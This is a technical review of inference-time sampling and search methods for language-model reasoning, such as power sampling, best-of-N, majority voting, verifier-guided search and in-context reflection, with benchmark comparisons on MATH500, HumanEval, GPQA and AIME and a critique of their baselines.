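With unlimited computing time, all these methods would sample from the power distribution, except where they take deliberate shortcuts such as considering only eight candidates. Talwar and colleagues argue that at practical budgets the methods search for probable responses instead of sampling from that distribution. When they ran Power-SMC with 64 traces, the effective number of traces fell to about 8 within 64 tokens of each reset, and the final traces had only six distinct beginnings among them. Raising α made the Metropolis–Hastings sampler settle on a probable response and stop exploring. A much simpler program, which kept the four most probable of 16 partial traces every 64 tokens and copied them, did about as well as Power-SMC on MATH500.

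Sampling exactly from the power distribution might even be harmful. Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models to reproduce it, and the base model Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into responses that were far too short. To see why this can happen, suppose a model prints one particular bare answer 1% of the time, and otherwise writes one of 10⁶⁸ equally likely 600-token solutions. With α = 4, the bare answer has a weight of 0.01⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Each solution has a weight of about 10⁻²⁷², so together they have a weight of only about 10⁻²⁰⁴. The power distribution would almost always print the bare answer, although the base model writes a full solution 99% of the time.

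A practical Metropolis–Hastings sampler would almost never find the bare answer. It would start with a full solution, so it would have to cut near the beginning and then sample an opening that low temperature makes extremely rare. Consistent with this, Karan and Du found that power sampling with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 produced an average of 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary sampling. Matching the power distribution therefore can't by itself explain the benefit of these methods, which probably depends on starting from low-temperature drafts and making limited improvements to them.

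### When likely traces are wrong

Every method that ranks traces by probability assumes that probable traces tend to be correct. Guo and colleagues found some evidence for this, as models tended to be more uncertain over the course of wrong answers than right ones. But the strength of the link varies, and *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that the gains from favouring probable responses depend on the model and the task.

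*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes the favourable case, in which a correct answer is more probable than any single wrong one, but the wrong ones together are more probable than the correct one. Suppose one correct trace has probability 0.30 and five wrong traces have probability 0.14 each. Ordinary sampling is right 30% of the time, and sampling from the power distribution with α = 4 raises this to 81%.

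If the labels are reversed, so that the 0.30 trace is wrong and the other five are correct, the same sharpening lowers the success rate from 70% to 19%. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, show how this can damage majority voting. If the five correct traces share an answer, a vote among ordinary samples will usually choose that answer, but a vote among sharpened samples will usually choose the wrong answer. They also note that the effect of a given α varies greatly between problems. It changes little when the traces have similar probabilities, but it can leave almost all the weight on one trace when the gaps are large.

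Sharpening also can't produce a solution that the base model effectively never writes. A probability of zero stays zero at any power, and with α = 4, a trace that was ten times less probable than another becomes 10,000 times less probable. Look-ahead can favour a good trace that begins with an unlikely token, but only if the program includes that token among its candidates. Nguyen and colleagues therefore assume that base models already give correct solutions a non-trivial probability. If low-temperature sampling from a base model produces a valid trace once in a million attempts, a set of 64 traces will almost certainly contain no valid ones.

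## How much reasoning do these samplers recover?

When Karan and Du sampled from Qwen2.5-Math-7B at a temperature of 1, 49.6% of its answers to MATH500 problems were right. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 raised the score to 69.0%, and power sampling raised it to 74.8%. A version of the model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, scored 78.5%, so power sampling came within 4 points of it without changing any weights. But lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute, was enough to get 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gained.

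They repeated the comparison on HumanEval's programming tasks and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model and test | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
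| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

In eight of the nine rows, low temperature accounts for 60% to 80% of the gain from power sampling. The exception is Phi-3.5-mini on GPQA.

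Power sampling beat GRPO on HumanEval with all three models, but the GRPO versions had trained only on mathematics, so the comparison measures how well that training carries over to programming. Phi-3.5-mini is also a poor test case because it was already instruction-tuned and so isn't a base model. GRPO hardly worked on it either. Training added 0.6 points on MATH500 and cut its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so power sampling's 60-point HumanEval lead with this model mostly reflects a bad training run. On a task that asked for all strings beginning with a given prefix, the trained model's code looked for the prefix written twice.

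The GPQA results are hard to interpret because guessing would score 25%. Each question is worth half a point, so Qwen2.5-7B's 4-point gain amounts to eight more correct answers.

### Faster samplers, similar scores

Several groups built faster samplers in 2026 and tested them on the same models. The table gives their scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Sampler | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | Speed against the original sampler |
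|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karan and Du (original) | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% | – |
| Ji and colleagues | 75.8% | 60.4% | 40.9% | about 11 times faster |
| Azizi and colleagues | 76.1% | 64.0% | 33.3% | about 12 times faster |
| Guo and colleagues | 75.8% | 62.2% | 42.4% | up to 12.6 times faster |
| *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling* | 76.7% | 61.8% | 42.6% | 9% slower |

The speed gains are large, but most of the accuracy differences are too small to rank the methods. The five MATH500 scores span 1.9 points, which is about the standard error of a single score near 75% on 500 problems. Guo and colleagues also took the accuracies of competing methods from earlier papers instead of rerunning those methods.

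The method also works on a larger base model, Qwen2.5-32B, where Ji and colleagues raised accuracy from 57.7% to 74.8% on MATH500 and from 39.2% to 79.3% on HumanEval. Low-temperature sampling reached 68.2% on MATH500 and 50.7% on HumanEval. Their sampler took 0.36 minutes per problem, compared with 4.1 minutes for the original sampler.

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling* adds a second signal to likelihood. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output becomes next-token probabilities. A program can convert the output of earlier layers in the same way, to see how uncertain the model still is at that depth. For each token, the method finds the first of seven checked layers at which this uncertainty is close to zero. It divides the layer's number by the total number of layers and averages over the trace to get a depth D between 0 and 1. The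 sampler then targets

p(x)^α × e^(5D)

which favours traces on which the model stays uncertain until later layers. The idea came from comparing base models with their trained versions, which tend to settle on a token later.

D is a weak signal. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one has the larger D only about 60% of the time. The formula also limits D's influence. A difference of 0.1 in D changes a trace's weight by a factor of 1.6, while a difference of 1 in log-probability changes it by a factor of 55 when α = 4. D therefore affects the choice only between traces with almost equal probability. Even so, the paper reports higher scores than the original sampler in all 12 combinations of model and test, typically by about 4 points.

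These comparisons warrant caution. The paper describes its GRPO models as newly trained on a different set of problems, yet all nine GRPO scores that can be compared with earlier papers match to the third decimal place. If the scores were copied from those papers, the methods may not all have been tested under the same conditions.

### The baseline matters

The apparent gain depends on how well the experimenter sets up ordinary sampling. With plain samples from Qwen2.5-7B, Azizi and colleagues scored 64.0% on HumanEval, almost twice Karan and Du's 32.9% and slightly more than Karan and Du's score with power sampling. When Azizi and colleagues ran Karan and Du's sampler in their own setup, it scored 76.2%, a gain of 12 points instead of 29. The prompt or the grading program may explain the difference. Karan and Du's 32.9% could also be a mistake, since they report identical plain-sampling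 scores for two different Qwen models on both HumanEval and GPQA.

Azizi and colleagues conclude that their sampler beats GRPO by 22 points on this test, but the GRPO score they use, 56.1%, is the one Karan and Du published. That score would put the trained model 8 points below the untrained one, so the comparison probably mixes two setups.

On MATH500, plain sampling from the same model scored 34.5% in Yue and colleagues' tests, 39.0% in Talwar and colleagues', and 49.8% in Karan and Du's. Part of a sampler's gain may therefore come from producing a readable answer or a good opening, which a better prompt could also do. Azizi and colleagues used a strict program to extract GPQA answers, and plain samples from Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.7%, below the level of guessing, which suggests that the program failed to extract some of the answers. A stronger baseline would be ordinary low-temperature sampling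 with a well-chosen opening, like the two-token openings that raised Olmo's score by 36 points.

### Choosing the best of N

Talwar and colleagues asked whether simpler ways of finding probable responses would do as well. They tested best-of-N on responses drawn at a temperature of 0.25, as well as their simple search over 16 partial traces. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with responses limited to 1,564 tokens:

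| Method | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 39.0% | 28.6% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% | 31.4% |
| Best of N by total probability | 62.6% | 32.2% |
| Best of N by average log-probability | 67.2% | 32.2% |
| Search over partial traces | 70.0% | 29.7% |
| Power-SMC, by Azizi and colleagues | 70.6% | 31.9% |

On MATH500, best-of-N by average log-probability recovers 28.2 points of Power-SMC's 31.6-point gain, or 89%. Most of this again comes from low temperature. Power-SMC gains 7.5 points over low temperature alone, of which best-of-N recovers 4.1 and the search over partial traces recovers 6.9. On GPQA, all the methods score within a few questions of one another.

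Best-of-N depends heavily on how the program ranks the responses. Ranking by total probability favours short responses and did no better than taking a single low-temperature sample. This may explain why other groups found best-of-N less useful. Ji and colleagues chose the most probable of 32 responses and got 65.0% with the same model, while Azizi and colleagues chose from 64 and got 67.0%. The search mostly avoids the bias towards short responses because it compares partial traces of the same length, which total and average log-probability rank identically.

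Getting closer to the power distribution didn't reliably improve accuracy. The models that Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned to match that distribution scored higher than Power-SMC on GPQA with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (41.0% against 35.8%) but lower on MATH500 with Phi-3.5-mini (43.6% against 46.6%). Karan and Du's tests also fit the view that these methods work as a limited search. Two rewrites per block raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, and going from two to ten added about as much again. Accuracy stopped rising after that, although ten rewrites are probably far too few to reach the power distribution.

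### More weight on correct traces, worse votes

Majority voting can beat both the sampler and GRPO training on problems with short answers. Ji and colleagues scored 78.9% on MATH500 by voting over 16 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 75.8% for their own sampler and 78.5% for the GRPO-trained model. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, voting scored 67.0% and their sampler scored 70.8%.

Yang and colleagues found that voting among sharpened samples can backfire even when sharpening puts more total weight on correct traces. Suppose a model can write three correct traces with probability 0.15 each, one wrong trace with probability 0.20, and 35 other wrong traces with probability 0.01 each, and the wrong traces all have different answers.

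| Answer | Ordinary samples | Power distribution, α = 4 | Rank-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, three traces | 45% | 49% | 49% |
| Most common wrong answer | 20% | 51% | 22% |
| The other 35 wrong answers together | 35% | 0.01% | 29% |

Sampling from the power distribution makes a single sample more likely to be right, but a vote among many samples will now tend to choose the wrong answer. Sharpening removed the scattered wrong answers, which were each too rare to win the vote, and moved most of their probability to the most probable wrong trace.

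In one setting that Yang and colleagues measured, the average weight on correct answers rose from 43.3% to 46.4%, but the correct answer went from leading the strongest competing answer by an average of 13.2 points to trailing it by an average of 7.2 points.

To test the effect on accuracy, they drew eight ordinary samples per problem and gave each a vote proportional to p³. Ordinary samples already appear in proportion to p, so this approximates voting under the power distribution with α = 4. The weighted vote did worse than a plain vote in seven of nine combinations of model and test. In the worst case, the 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model's accuracy on a set of olympiad-style problems fell from 34.1% with the plain vote to 15.7% with the weighted vote. A single random sample scored 21.5%, so the most probable traces were right less often than average on that test.

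Their proposed fix uses the rank of a trace's probability instead of its size. If u is the share of samples that are no more probable than the trace, its vote is proportional to

exp(1 − (1 − min(u/0.75, 1))²)

Traces in roughly the top quarter all get the same weight, and no trace can have more than e (about 2.7) times the weight of another. In the example, u is 0.35 for the scattered traces, 0.80 for the correct ones and 1 for the strongest wrong one. The correct traces and the strongest wrong one therefore get equal weights, and the right answer keeps its lead. This method prevents the damage, but it is only slightly better than a plain vote. In the nine tests, it beat a plain vote five times, by at most 1.5 points, and never lost by more than about 1 point.

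All three models in these tests were trained further after pretraining, so the size of the effect may differ in base models. The arithmetic applies to any model whose most probable trace is wrong.

### No consistent gain on AIME

The tests so far mostly involve problems with short solutions. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues compared Karan and Du's power sampler with greedy decoding and with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 on MATH-500 and AIME. Ordinary sampling at 0.6 is harder to beat than sampling at 1 because it already includes some of the benefit of a lower temperature. The figures for ordinary sampling and power sampling are averages over eight runs.

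| Test and base model | Greedy | Temperature 0.6 | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 74.6% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8% | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
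| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

On MATH-500, power sampling scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than ordinary sampling, or 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME, it helped in one case out of four, and there it only matched greedy decoding. Greedy decoding ran only once, so a 3-point difference in its score is a single problem. These results can't show that power sampling lowers accuracy on AIME, but they give no sign of gains as large as those on MATH-500.

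The sampler also raised the share of AIME responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Any method that favours probable text is prone to repetition. Once a phrase has repeated several times, the model may give each further token a probability of about 0.999. A loop of 1,000 such tokens then lowers the log-probability of the response by only about 1, while 100 tokens of real working with a typical probability of 0.9 lower it by about 10.5.

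All methods had a limit of 8,192 tokens, up from 3,072 in Karan and Du's tests. The higher limit was necessary because the base model's AIME responses averaged 3,248 tokens. But Zhang and colleagues kept the original settings of 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block. If the blocks divide the limit evenly, each is 512 tokens long. An average AIME response would then get about one rewrite for every 46 tokens, compared with one for every 17 in Karan and Du's MATH500 tests. More rewrites might improve the AIME scores but would take more compute.

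Power sampling also didn't extend the range of problems that Qwen3-4B solved. Over eight runs on MATH-500, it solved 400 problems at least once, while ordinary sampling solved 408. Two problems were solved only by power sampling and ten only by ordinary sampling. Karan and Du got a better result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose pass@k was higher with power sampling than with ordinary sampling until the two met at large k. In both cases, the higher pass@1 came mainly from solving the same problems more reliably.

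### When are likely traces right?

How much reasoning these samplers recover depends partly on the difficulty of the problem. Sharpening helps when a correct trace is more probable than any single wrong one, which is more plausible if the model already solves the problem fairly often. Qwen3-4B was right in 71% of its ordinary samples on MATH-500 but in about 10% on AIME. Samplers can also produce much more probable traces without being correct much more often. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that on harder mathematics tests, power sampling consistently raised the model's own likelihood score, but raised the true score often rather than consistently.

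The length of the trace also matters. Suppose a correct and a wrong trace differ in one decisive token, a digit to which the model gives a probability of 0.95 if it is right and 0.05 if it is wrong. The correct trace then has an advantage of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, in log-probability. The traces also differ in wording that doesn't affect the answer. If this wording adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 per token, the total noise grows with the square root of the trace's length, while the advantage stays at about 2.9.

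| Length of both traces | Chance that the correct trace is more probable |
|---|---|
| 60 tokens | 67% |
| 600 tokens | 56% |
| 6,000 tokens | 52% |

The samplers may do better than this on real errors, because a model that has gone wrong often stays uncertain for many tokens, so the correct trace's advantage grows with length too. They may also do worse, for example when a model confidently repeats a familiar mistake.

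The published results fit both explanations. The gains over low-temperature sampling are largest on short programs and moderate competition problems, and they disappear on AIME, where problems are harder and traces are several times longer. None of these tests varied trace length while keeping the difficulty of each step fixed, though the synthetic school and zoo problems would allow this. The scores also don't measure how many of the additional successes have valid steps.

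## Can checking and revising beat the exponential decay?

A power sampler can rewrite part of a trace, but it chooses which version to keep using only the model's own probabilities. Knowing where a trace went wrong helps far more, because a program can then keep the steps before the error.

Suppose each step is correct with probability p and a checker always judges steps correctly. If the program redraws each step until the checker accepts it, it needs 1/p draws per step on average, or n/p draws for a trace of n steps. If it can check only finished traces, it needs p⁻ⁿ traces on average. With p = 0.5 and n = 20, the first method draws 40 single steps on average, while the second draws about a million whole traces.

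| Steps | Per-step accuracy | Whole traces needed | Steps in those traces | Steps needed with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 1,050,000 | 21 million | 40 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 164 | 22 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 37,600 | 3.8 million | 111 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 273 | 101 |

If accuracy varies along the trace, with step i correct with probability pᵢ, a model sampling whole traces needs 1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) attempts on average to get a valid one. With a checker that lets it resample each step until it is correct, the model needs an average of 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ sampled steps. If accuracy fell steadily from 0.5 to 0.05 over 20 steps, the model would need about 109 sampled steps with the checker, compared with 5 trillion whole traces without it.

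Checking that each step is true isn't quite enough, because a program could still fill a trace with true but useless statements, such as "6 + 8 = 14" in the baker problem. An ideal checker would also identify which partial traces are likely to lead to a correct solution. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) scores a partial trace by the chance that the base model would complete it correctly, which Bachmann and colleagues call its potential. If a program multiplies the probability of each possible next step by the potential of the resulting partial trace, then rescales the products so they sum to 1, every trace it writes will be correct.

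Sampling alone can't supply these scores early in a trace, where they matter most. After a correct first step in the 20-step problem, the potential is only 0.5¹⁹, or one in 524,288. A few hundred trial continuations would almost certainly all fail, whether the first step was right or wrong.

### Searching a tree of steps

Some wrong turns become apparent only later. *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2025) gives the example of proving that a² + b² = 6c² has no solution in positive whole numbers with no common factor. Comparing remainders after division by 2 seems promising but fails, because a and b could both be odd. Dividing by 3 works because squares leave a remainder of 0 or 1, and a and b can't both be multiples of 3. The left side therefore leaves 1 or 2, while the right side leaves 0.

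Their method treats such choices as a tree and searches it depth first. The model extends one trace until it finishes the trace or writes a marker naming an earlier step to return to. If it writes a marker, the program removes the failed branch from the context, and the model tries again from that step.

The method works efficiently under two conditions. The model must have γ-local support, a chance of at least γ of writing a correct next step from any correct partial trace. After a wrong turn, it must almost always return to the last correct step. If the program allows B tries at each step, they all fail with probability at most (1 − γ)^B, which is below e^(−γB). Setting

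B = ln(T/δ)/γ, rounded up

where T is a limit on trace length, makes this at most δ/T per step, and so at most δ for the whole trace. With an allowance for rare backtracking errors, the search succeeds with probability at least 1 − 4δ and backtracks at most (B − 1)(T − 1) times.

For the 20-step problem with γ = 0.5, T = 22 and δ = 0.01, B is 16, and the search has at least a 96% chance of success with at most 315 backtracks. Even if every failed branch runs to the length limit, the search generates fewer than 7,000 steps in total.

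The second condition is strict. With these numbers, the proof holds only if the model returns to the wrong place no more than about once in 8,800 times. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that not going back far enough does little harm, since the model can backtrack again, but going back too far discards correct steps.

Simpler searches can still take exponential time. Tree of thoughts, an earlier method in which a prompted model proposes and evaluates steps, has a depth-first version that always backtracks one step at a time. If a mistake at step 1 becomes detectable only at step 20, and each step has two options, the search may have to try all 2¹⁹ continuations before it changes step 1.

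Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore train the model to choose where to return, and they assume a separate validator for finished solutions, so their method relies on more than sampling. Like LeCun's defenders, they argue that imitating published solutions gives a model little practice at backtracking. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) applies the same conditions in a framework for training language models.

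The method also assumes that γ stays well above zero as traces get longer. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"*, measured γ on a logic-circuit task whose steps get harder with depth. γ fell faster than linearly with depth in small models and fell less in frontier models. A search can still work if γ falls moderately, as the 109-step example shows, but not if it falls close to zero.

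### Revising within one context

Reasoning models usually leave their failed attempts in the context and try again. Wolf and colleagues analyse when this beats drawing independent samples. In their setup, each failed attempt leads to a reflection that marks one step as wrong. The mark multiplies that step's weight by e^(−η) whenever the model reaches the same point again. With η = 0.5, one mark cuts the weight by 39% and ten cut it by 99.3%.

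Their theorem assumes that:

- the model has γ-local support;
- once the same first error has occurred in m failed attempts, reflection marks it with probability at least r, and otherwise marks a later wrong step, never a correct one;
- the model never resumes from a partial trace that contains a marked step.

Suppose there is one correct solution of n steps and at most W possible next steps at each point. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model then finds the solution within roughly

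nWm + (nW/(rη)) × log(1/γ) + (1/r²) × log(1/δ)

attempts, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors. This grows in proportion to n, not exponentially.

The proof counts the possible first wrong steps in a trace. The correct path has n points with at most W options at each, so there are at most nW first wrong steps, even though there may be Wⁿ complete traces. Marking a first wrong step makes every trace that continues from it less likely. The number of marks needed to make each of these steps negligible is proportional to 1/η, up to a logarithmic factor. Dividing that number by r accounts for reflections that miss the first error.

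The constants matter at practical lengths. For n = 20, W = 2, m = 0, δ = 0.05 and γ = r = η = 0.5, the bound in the proof is about 5,500 attempts, while independent sampling needs about 3.1 million for the same 95% chance. But 5,500 attempts of 600 tokens each would take 3.3 million tokens in a single context. The bound is a worst case, and attempts can reuse earlier steps, so the actual total could be much lower.

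The bound also grows with the number of correct solutions. If a 20-step problem has two interchangeable correct steps at every point, it has about a million solutions, and the bound becomes about a million times larger although the problem is no harder. Each mark applies only after one exact sequence of steps, so the proof counts the same mistake separately after every equivalent sequence. A real model might learn from one mark to avoid that mistake after all the equivalent sequences.

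The procedure stops when an attempt is correct and has the model reflect only on failed attempts, so it also needs a way to tell whether each attempt is correct. On a problem without an answer key, the model would have to judge that itself.

### Errors noticed late and mistaken praise

The advantage disappears if reflection detects only late errors. Suppose reflection marks steps only in the second half of a trace until it has eliminated every error there, and every wrong partial trace in the first half can continue in at least two ways. Wolf and colleagues prove that the probability of a correct first step then stays at its initial value for the first 2^(n/2) failures.

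A mark changes the weight of only one step, so the first step's probability can't change until reflection marks a first step. A wrong first step leads to at least 2^(n/2) different wrong steps in the second half, and each failure can eliminate only one of them. For 20 steps, that means about 1,000 failures without progress on the first step, and for 100 steps, about 10¹⁵.

Short delays are less harmful. Under some extra assumptions, if reflection marks an error within d steps of the first one, the main term of the bound grows by a factor of 1 + W + W² + … + W^d, where W is the number of options per step. With three options, a delay of two steps multiplies the term by 13, and a delay of five multiplies it by 364.

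The other negative result is about praise, where reflection raises a step's weight instead of lowering it. Praising a wrong step must lower the chance of a correct solution, because the probabilities of the options at each point sum to 1. For example, if a right and a wrong step each have a probability of 0.5, praising the wrong one with η = 0.5 lowers the right one's probability to 0.38.

Wolf and colleagues conclude that eliminating wrong steps is more robust than reinforcing right ones. The proof alone doesn't establish this, because mistakenly criticising the right step in the same example also lowers its probability to 0.38. Their conclusion depends on errors being easier to recognise than correct steps, which is plausible for a slip in arithmetic but less so for a poor choice of strategy. The theorem still holds if each correct step is mistakenly criticised only a limited number of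 times, though more attempts are then needed.

### Imperfect checkers

A step checker that sometimes accepts wrong steps brings back the exponential decay, though at a slower rate. Suppose it accepts correct steps with probability s and wrong ones with probability u. The chance that an accepted step is correct is then

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × u)

With p = 0.5, s = 1 and u = 0.05, this is 0.952. A 20-step trace is then valid 38% of the time, compared with about one time in a million without checking. But the probability still falls toward zero as the trace gets longer, and at 100 steps it is 0.8%.

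Rohatgi and colleagues show how small errors compound when the checker scores partial traces instead of accepting or rejecting steps. In one example, a response is a string of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and it is correct if it contains no *c*. The checker never makes a mistake about *c* but overrates strings that end in *a*. If it overrates them by 10%, the sampler picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 400 letters, it writes about 210 *a*'s instead of 200, and the gap becomes easier to detect as strings get longer. Every string is still correct, so the errors in this example change only the mix of correct responses.

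In a second example, the score arrives one step late. It doesn't help in choosing the current step, so a sampler that only moves forward does no better than the base model. But it does show whether the previous step was good, which is useful to a sampler that can go back.

VGB builds a reasoning trace by randomly adding or deleting steps. The weight for adding a step is its base-model probability times the checker's score for the longer trace. The weight for deleting the last step is the checker's score for the current trace. If the checker overrates a partial trace, VGB reaches that trace too often but is also more likely to delete its last step. These effects cancel, so if the check of finished traces is exact, VGB produces correct traces in proportion to their base-model probabilities.

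If every score is within a fixed factor of the true value, the number of moves needed grows roughly with the cube of the length. This condition is demanding because, under strict validity, a partial trace with a false step has a true value of zero, so the checker must also score it zero. A second theorem requires accuracy only on average over correct traces, but gives a weaker guarantee and takes more moves.

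The experiments used short, simple tasks, such as completing strings of balanced brackets and writing Python test cases with Qwen2.5-0.5B. On the Python task, VGB matched the intended spread of lengths better than forward-only sampling, with an error of 70 versus 92. Neither task measures how well VGB handles long mathematical solutions.

These methods differ in what they add to the base model:

| Method | What guides it | What it adds |
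|---|---|---|
| Power sampling | The model's own probabilities | Nothing |
| Redrawing single steps | An exact verdict on each step | An outside checker, such as a proof assistant |
| Tree search by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | Learned backtracking | Further training and a validator |
| VGB, as tested on language models | Scores for partial traces | A small network trained on the base model's samples |
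| Revision within one context | The model's own reflections | Nothing, if the base model can find its errors and recognise success |

### Do base models notice their own errors?

Some base models check and revise their work much more often than others. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) had base models play Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen2.5-3B checked its results and abandoned failing approaches far more often than Llama-3.2-3B. Llama-3.1-70B generally did more of this than the smaller Llama, but it still rarely backtracked.

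Yet Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B started with similarly low scores. Qwen's checking habits became useful during reinforcement learning, and it reached about 60% accuracy afterward, compared with about 30% for Llama. So frequent checking isn't evidence that a base model can already find and repair its errors.

A more direct test is to give a model a wrong trace and see whether it recovers. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) did this with 40 checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of Olmo 2 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Some traces contained errors that another model had planted, and others were the Olmo models' own failures. The researchers added "Wait," after the wrong trace and let the model continue.

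The models recovered at least once from planted errors in 231 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and test, and from their own errors in 154 of 240. Accuracy rose with pretraining compute, and its correlation with the logarithm of compute averaged 0.76.

This is good evidence that the ability to recover begins to develop before reinforcement learning, but a single recovery is an easy standard to meet when each test with planted errors had 605 to 9,070 questions. The study also counted any right answer after a wrong trace as reflection, even if the model never mentioned an error and solved the problem from scratch. Because the researchers added "Wait," only after wrong traces, the models didn't have to identify which traces were wrong.

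Base models can also produce such words without help. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "Aha", "wait" and similar phrases when answering 500 MATH questions. The same study found that reflection didn't necessarily go with higher accuracy, but it measured this in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained with reinforcement learning. A model may also reflect more on harder problems, which would hide some of the benefit. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that reflection is present in DeepSeek-V3-Base and the Qwen2.5 base models but doesn't raise accuracy by itself.

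Whether reflection helps probably depends on how much easier a task is to check than to solve, since extra guesses within a trace do little good if the model can't recognise a right one. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.2-3B, before they trained it, was better at checking a Countdown equation than at finding one, and that its pass@k was higher for traces with more checks. When multiplying long numbers, it had little ability to check its work.

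Wolf and colleagues tested whether the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, rather than a base model, could find the first error in a solution. They planted one wrong calculation in chains of arithmetic and in solutions to equations, told the model that there was a mistake, and asked it to find the earliest one. It often picked the right step, but sometimes picked a later one.

On AIME 2025, they tested Qwen2.5 models that had been trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. They cut each trace about every 1,000 tokens and sampled 100 final answers from each point. In successful traces, the chance of a right answer generally rose towards 1, partly because selecting only successful traces makes the average rise. Between one "Wait" and the next, most changes in this chance were small. A few were large increases, but some were decreases.

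Many failed traces also broke the theorem's rule against resuming from a step already marked as wrong. With top-p sampling, 48% of the failed traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter model did this, compared with 28% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model. With greedy decoding, the shares were 83% and 44%. Even models trained on long traces full of reflection often returned to ideas they had already rejected.

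## What does training add that sampling does not?

Reinforcement learning with an automatic answer check can nearly double a base model's pass@1 on AIME problems without showing it any written solutions. Researchers explain such gains in two ways. On the sharpening view, training makes the model more likely to write correct traces it could already produce. On the discovery view, training leads to traces that the base model would not produce in any practical number of samples.

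Strictly speaking, all of this training is reweighting, because plain sampling gives nearly every trace a probability above zero. The two views differ over how much training changes these probabilities. If training raises the chance of a valid trace from 20% to 80%, seven or eight samples from the base model would match one from the trained model, given a way to recognise the valid trace. If training raises the chance from one in ten million to 20%, the base model would need more than two million samples to do the same.

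### Shared successes and familiar text

Yue and colleagues support the sharpening view partly by comparing which problems models solve before and after training. On AIME 2024, the trained Qwen2.5-7B solved no problem that its base model had missed. The result was similar in programming, though the starting model was instruction-tuned. On a range of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, 19 of which the starting model had also solved.

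After 450 steps of GRPO on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on those problems had risen from 9.9% to 42.5%, but its coverage had fallen even on these training problems, with pass@256 dropping from 67.2% to 64.3%. Training also didn't make the model reliable on many problems that the base model solved only occasionally. On the separate Omni-MATH test problems, the best of six training algorithms reached a pass@1 of 28.1%, far below the base model's pass@256 of 69.1%.

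Yue and colleagues also tested how predictable the trained model's responses were to the base model. For two randomly chosen AIME problems, they drew 16 responses from each model and calculated the base model's perplexity on all of them. The trained model's responses had perplexities similar to those of the base model's own most predictable responses. They conclude that the base model was already likely to generate such reasoning.

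Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity is a weak test of this claim because it averages over all the tokens. If a 600-token solution has a perplexity of 1.30, replacing one ordinary token with a decisive one to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity only to 1.33. A trace can therefore have low perplexity and still contain a token that the base model would almost never sample.

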